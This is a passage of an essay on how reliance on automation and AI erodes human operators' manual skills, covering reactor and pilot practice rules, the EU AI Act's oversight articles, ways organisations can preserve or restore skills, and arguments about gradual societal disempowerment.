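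The test and the abnormal events matter because an operator could presumably work 56 quiet hours without having to take over from the automation. The required shifts probably do more to keep operators familiar with the plant than to prepare them for an emergency.

American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Pilots could easily meet this minimum and still be noticeably out of practice. The long-haul pilots who flew less precisely in the German experiment had made two or three landings in the previous month, and at that rate they would make six to nine in 90 days.

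In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual flying errors and urged, but did not require, airlines to include more manual flying in training and on normal flights. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the agency. According to Gan and Gan, the audit found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was also not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not know whether its advice had had any effect.

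Gan and Gan suggest that organisations that check work with AI could copy the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without AI, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect rather than on hours worked. To score the test, testers could plant known errors in material they had already checked.

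Such tests would have to be fairly large. By their estimate, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish people who detect half the errors from people who detect 90 per cent. It could not reliably detect the skill lost in a single period. It would also measure only how well people find the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

### What European law asks of overseers

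Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

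Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should keep that competence when the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they still have it. A stop button is also of little use to operators whose process cannot stop, such as a pilot in the air or the staff of Norsk Hydro's potlines.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that both apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, including safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of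 the standards by October 2026.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A power company could therefore install a system in 2027 and run it for years without having to follow either article.

Aviation is treated separately. When the EU writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but not Article 26. This omission may not matter much, because aviation law already requires licences and regular training, but it leaves aviation regulators to decide how much unaided practice pilots and controllers need.

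The 2026 amendment also weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The EU's reason was that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

### Individuals can usually relearn

Whether a lost skill can be recovered depends partly on who lost it. People who forget a skill from lack of use generally relearn it faster than they first learned it. The American rule that lets reactor operators return after 40 supervised hours relies on a similar assumption, although some of these operators may have missed only a few shifts.

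The study of Norwegian endoscopists comes closest, among the experiments on AI, to testing whether the loss can be prevented or reversed. The endoscopists performed about as well after giving up their detection software as they had before using it. This is reassuring whether they had kept their skill or quickly regained it, but it applies only to people who once had the skill.

### Organisations need teachers and equipment

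A company can lose the ability to teach the skill itself. Suppose that 40 people can run a plant by hand, that two of them retire each year, and that the company stops training replacements. After 15 years, ten are left. If the company resumes training then, and each operator, including the new ones, can train one person a year, it will be back to 40 within three years. If it waits 20 years, nobody will be left to teach.

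The example is too optimistic about the company that acts after 15 years, because its ten remaining experts would be badly out of practice. But it explains why a manager might not worry. For most of those 20 years the loss is easy to reverse, and the plant's daily output would not show that this was about to change.

Companies may also automate the work on which beginners learn. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the ones AI agents are most likely to take over first. They suggest that software for distributing work should track each junior employee's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond their current ability. The employee could have AI help at first, then gradually less. To maintain experienced workers' skills, the software would also occasionally assign them work that a machine could do more efficiently. Mitchell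 and colleagues similarly want organisations that use AI agents to rotate the people who supervise them, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the work.

These measures are sensible, but they make work slower or more expensive now in return for a benefit that may never be needed. A company would cut them first in a bad year unless somebody outside it required them.

Manual equipment, such as the old switches that Ukrainian crews used in 2015, can disappear as well, and reinstalling it might take months, too long to help in an emergency. Bainbridge mentioned a proposal to keep directly wired instruments for the most important readings and use computer displays only for the details.

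Some organisations have restored a skill after letting it lapse. In the 2000s the US Navy phased out teaching celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, after satellite positioning had made it seem unnecessary. The US Naval Academy began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The Navy spent training time on a skill its officers might never need, which sceptics doubt organisations will do.

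This skill was relatively easy to recover, though, because merchant navy officers had continued to learn it and textbooks and published tables set out the method. By contrast, an experienced plant operator's judgement may exist only in that person's head and in the habits of a particular control room. Even for navigation, a short course teaches officers to take a position from the stars but does not make them as good at it as navigators who did it every night. The Navy's decision is therefore evidence that a lost skill can sometimes be recovered, but it is weak evidence about skills that nobody wrote down.

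### Competition and dependence

The strongest arguments for permanent loss of control concern whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour and thinking. If AI replaces both, that reason disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight would be slower than their competitors and might go out of business, so managers would give up control even if they would rather keep it.

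Skills could start to decline before a job is automated. If young people expect AI to take over the job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Even if air traffic control jobs never disappeared, for example, the profession could be affected if good candidates stopped applying because they expected them to.

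Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the process might be impossible to reverse, which Hollnagel did not. Voters and governments can normally correct a harmful trend, but their ability to do so could weaken as this one grew. Companies that grow rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of still more AI, while people whose labour no longer mattered would have less power to object. They conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible".

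*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar path. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take back control. The paper compares this dependence to our reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

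Societies depend completely on electricity, yet people still operate, regulate and rebuild their grids, so the comparison with electricity is less alarming than intended. Dependence makes a system disruptive to switch off, but people can still control it if they can change how it works. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that people would lose the understanding and skill to change it, which the grid example does not support.

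Both works describe what could happen and do not measure how far it has happened in any industry. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also about influence over economies, culture and states. People could lose that influence even if every pilot could still fly by hand, and an industry could lose all its manual skill even if society kept firm control over what the machines were for. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the pressure to remove people would probably ease, but this would not restore skills already lost.

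Regulation can also stop competition from eroding skill. An airline would gain nothing by cutting its pilots' practice below the legal minimum, because those pilots would not be allowed to fly, and its competitors face the same minimum. Safety-critical industries, unlike most, have strong regulators who already count shifts and landings, so they are better placed to prevent the kind of decline Kulveit and colleagues describe.

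They would probably reply that such rules last only as long as governments are willing to resist the companies that want to relax them. European regulators have so far kept two pilots at the controls during cruise despite pressure from manufacturers, but they did so when nobody could show that one pilot was as safe as two. If machines become clearly safer than people in normal operation, rules that keep people in practice will be harder to defend, because each hour of practice by hand would add a small but measurable risk and would help only in an emergency that might never come.
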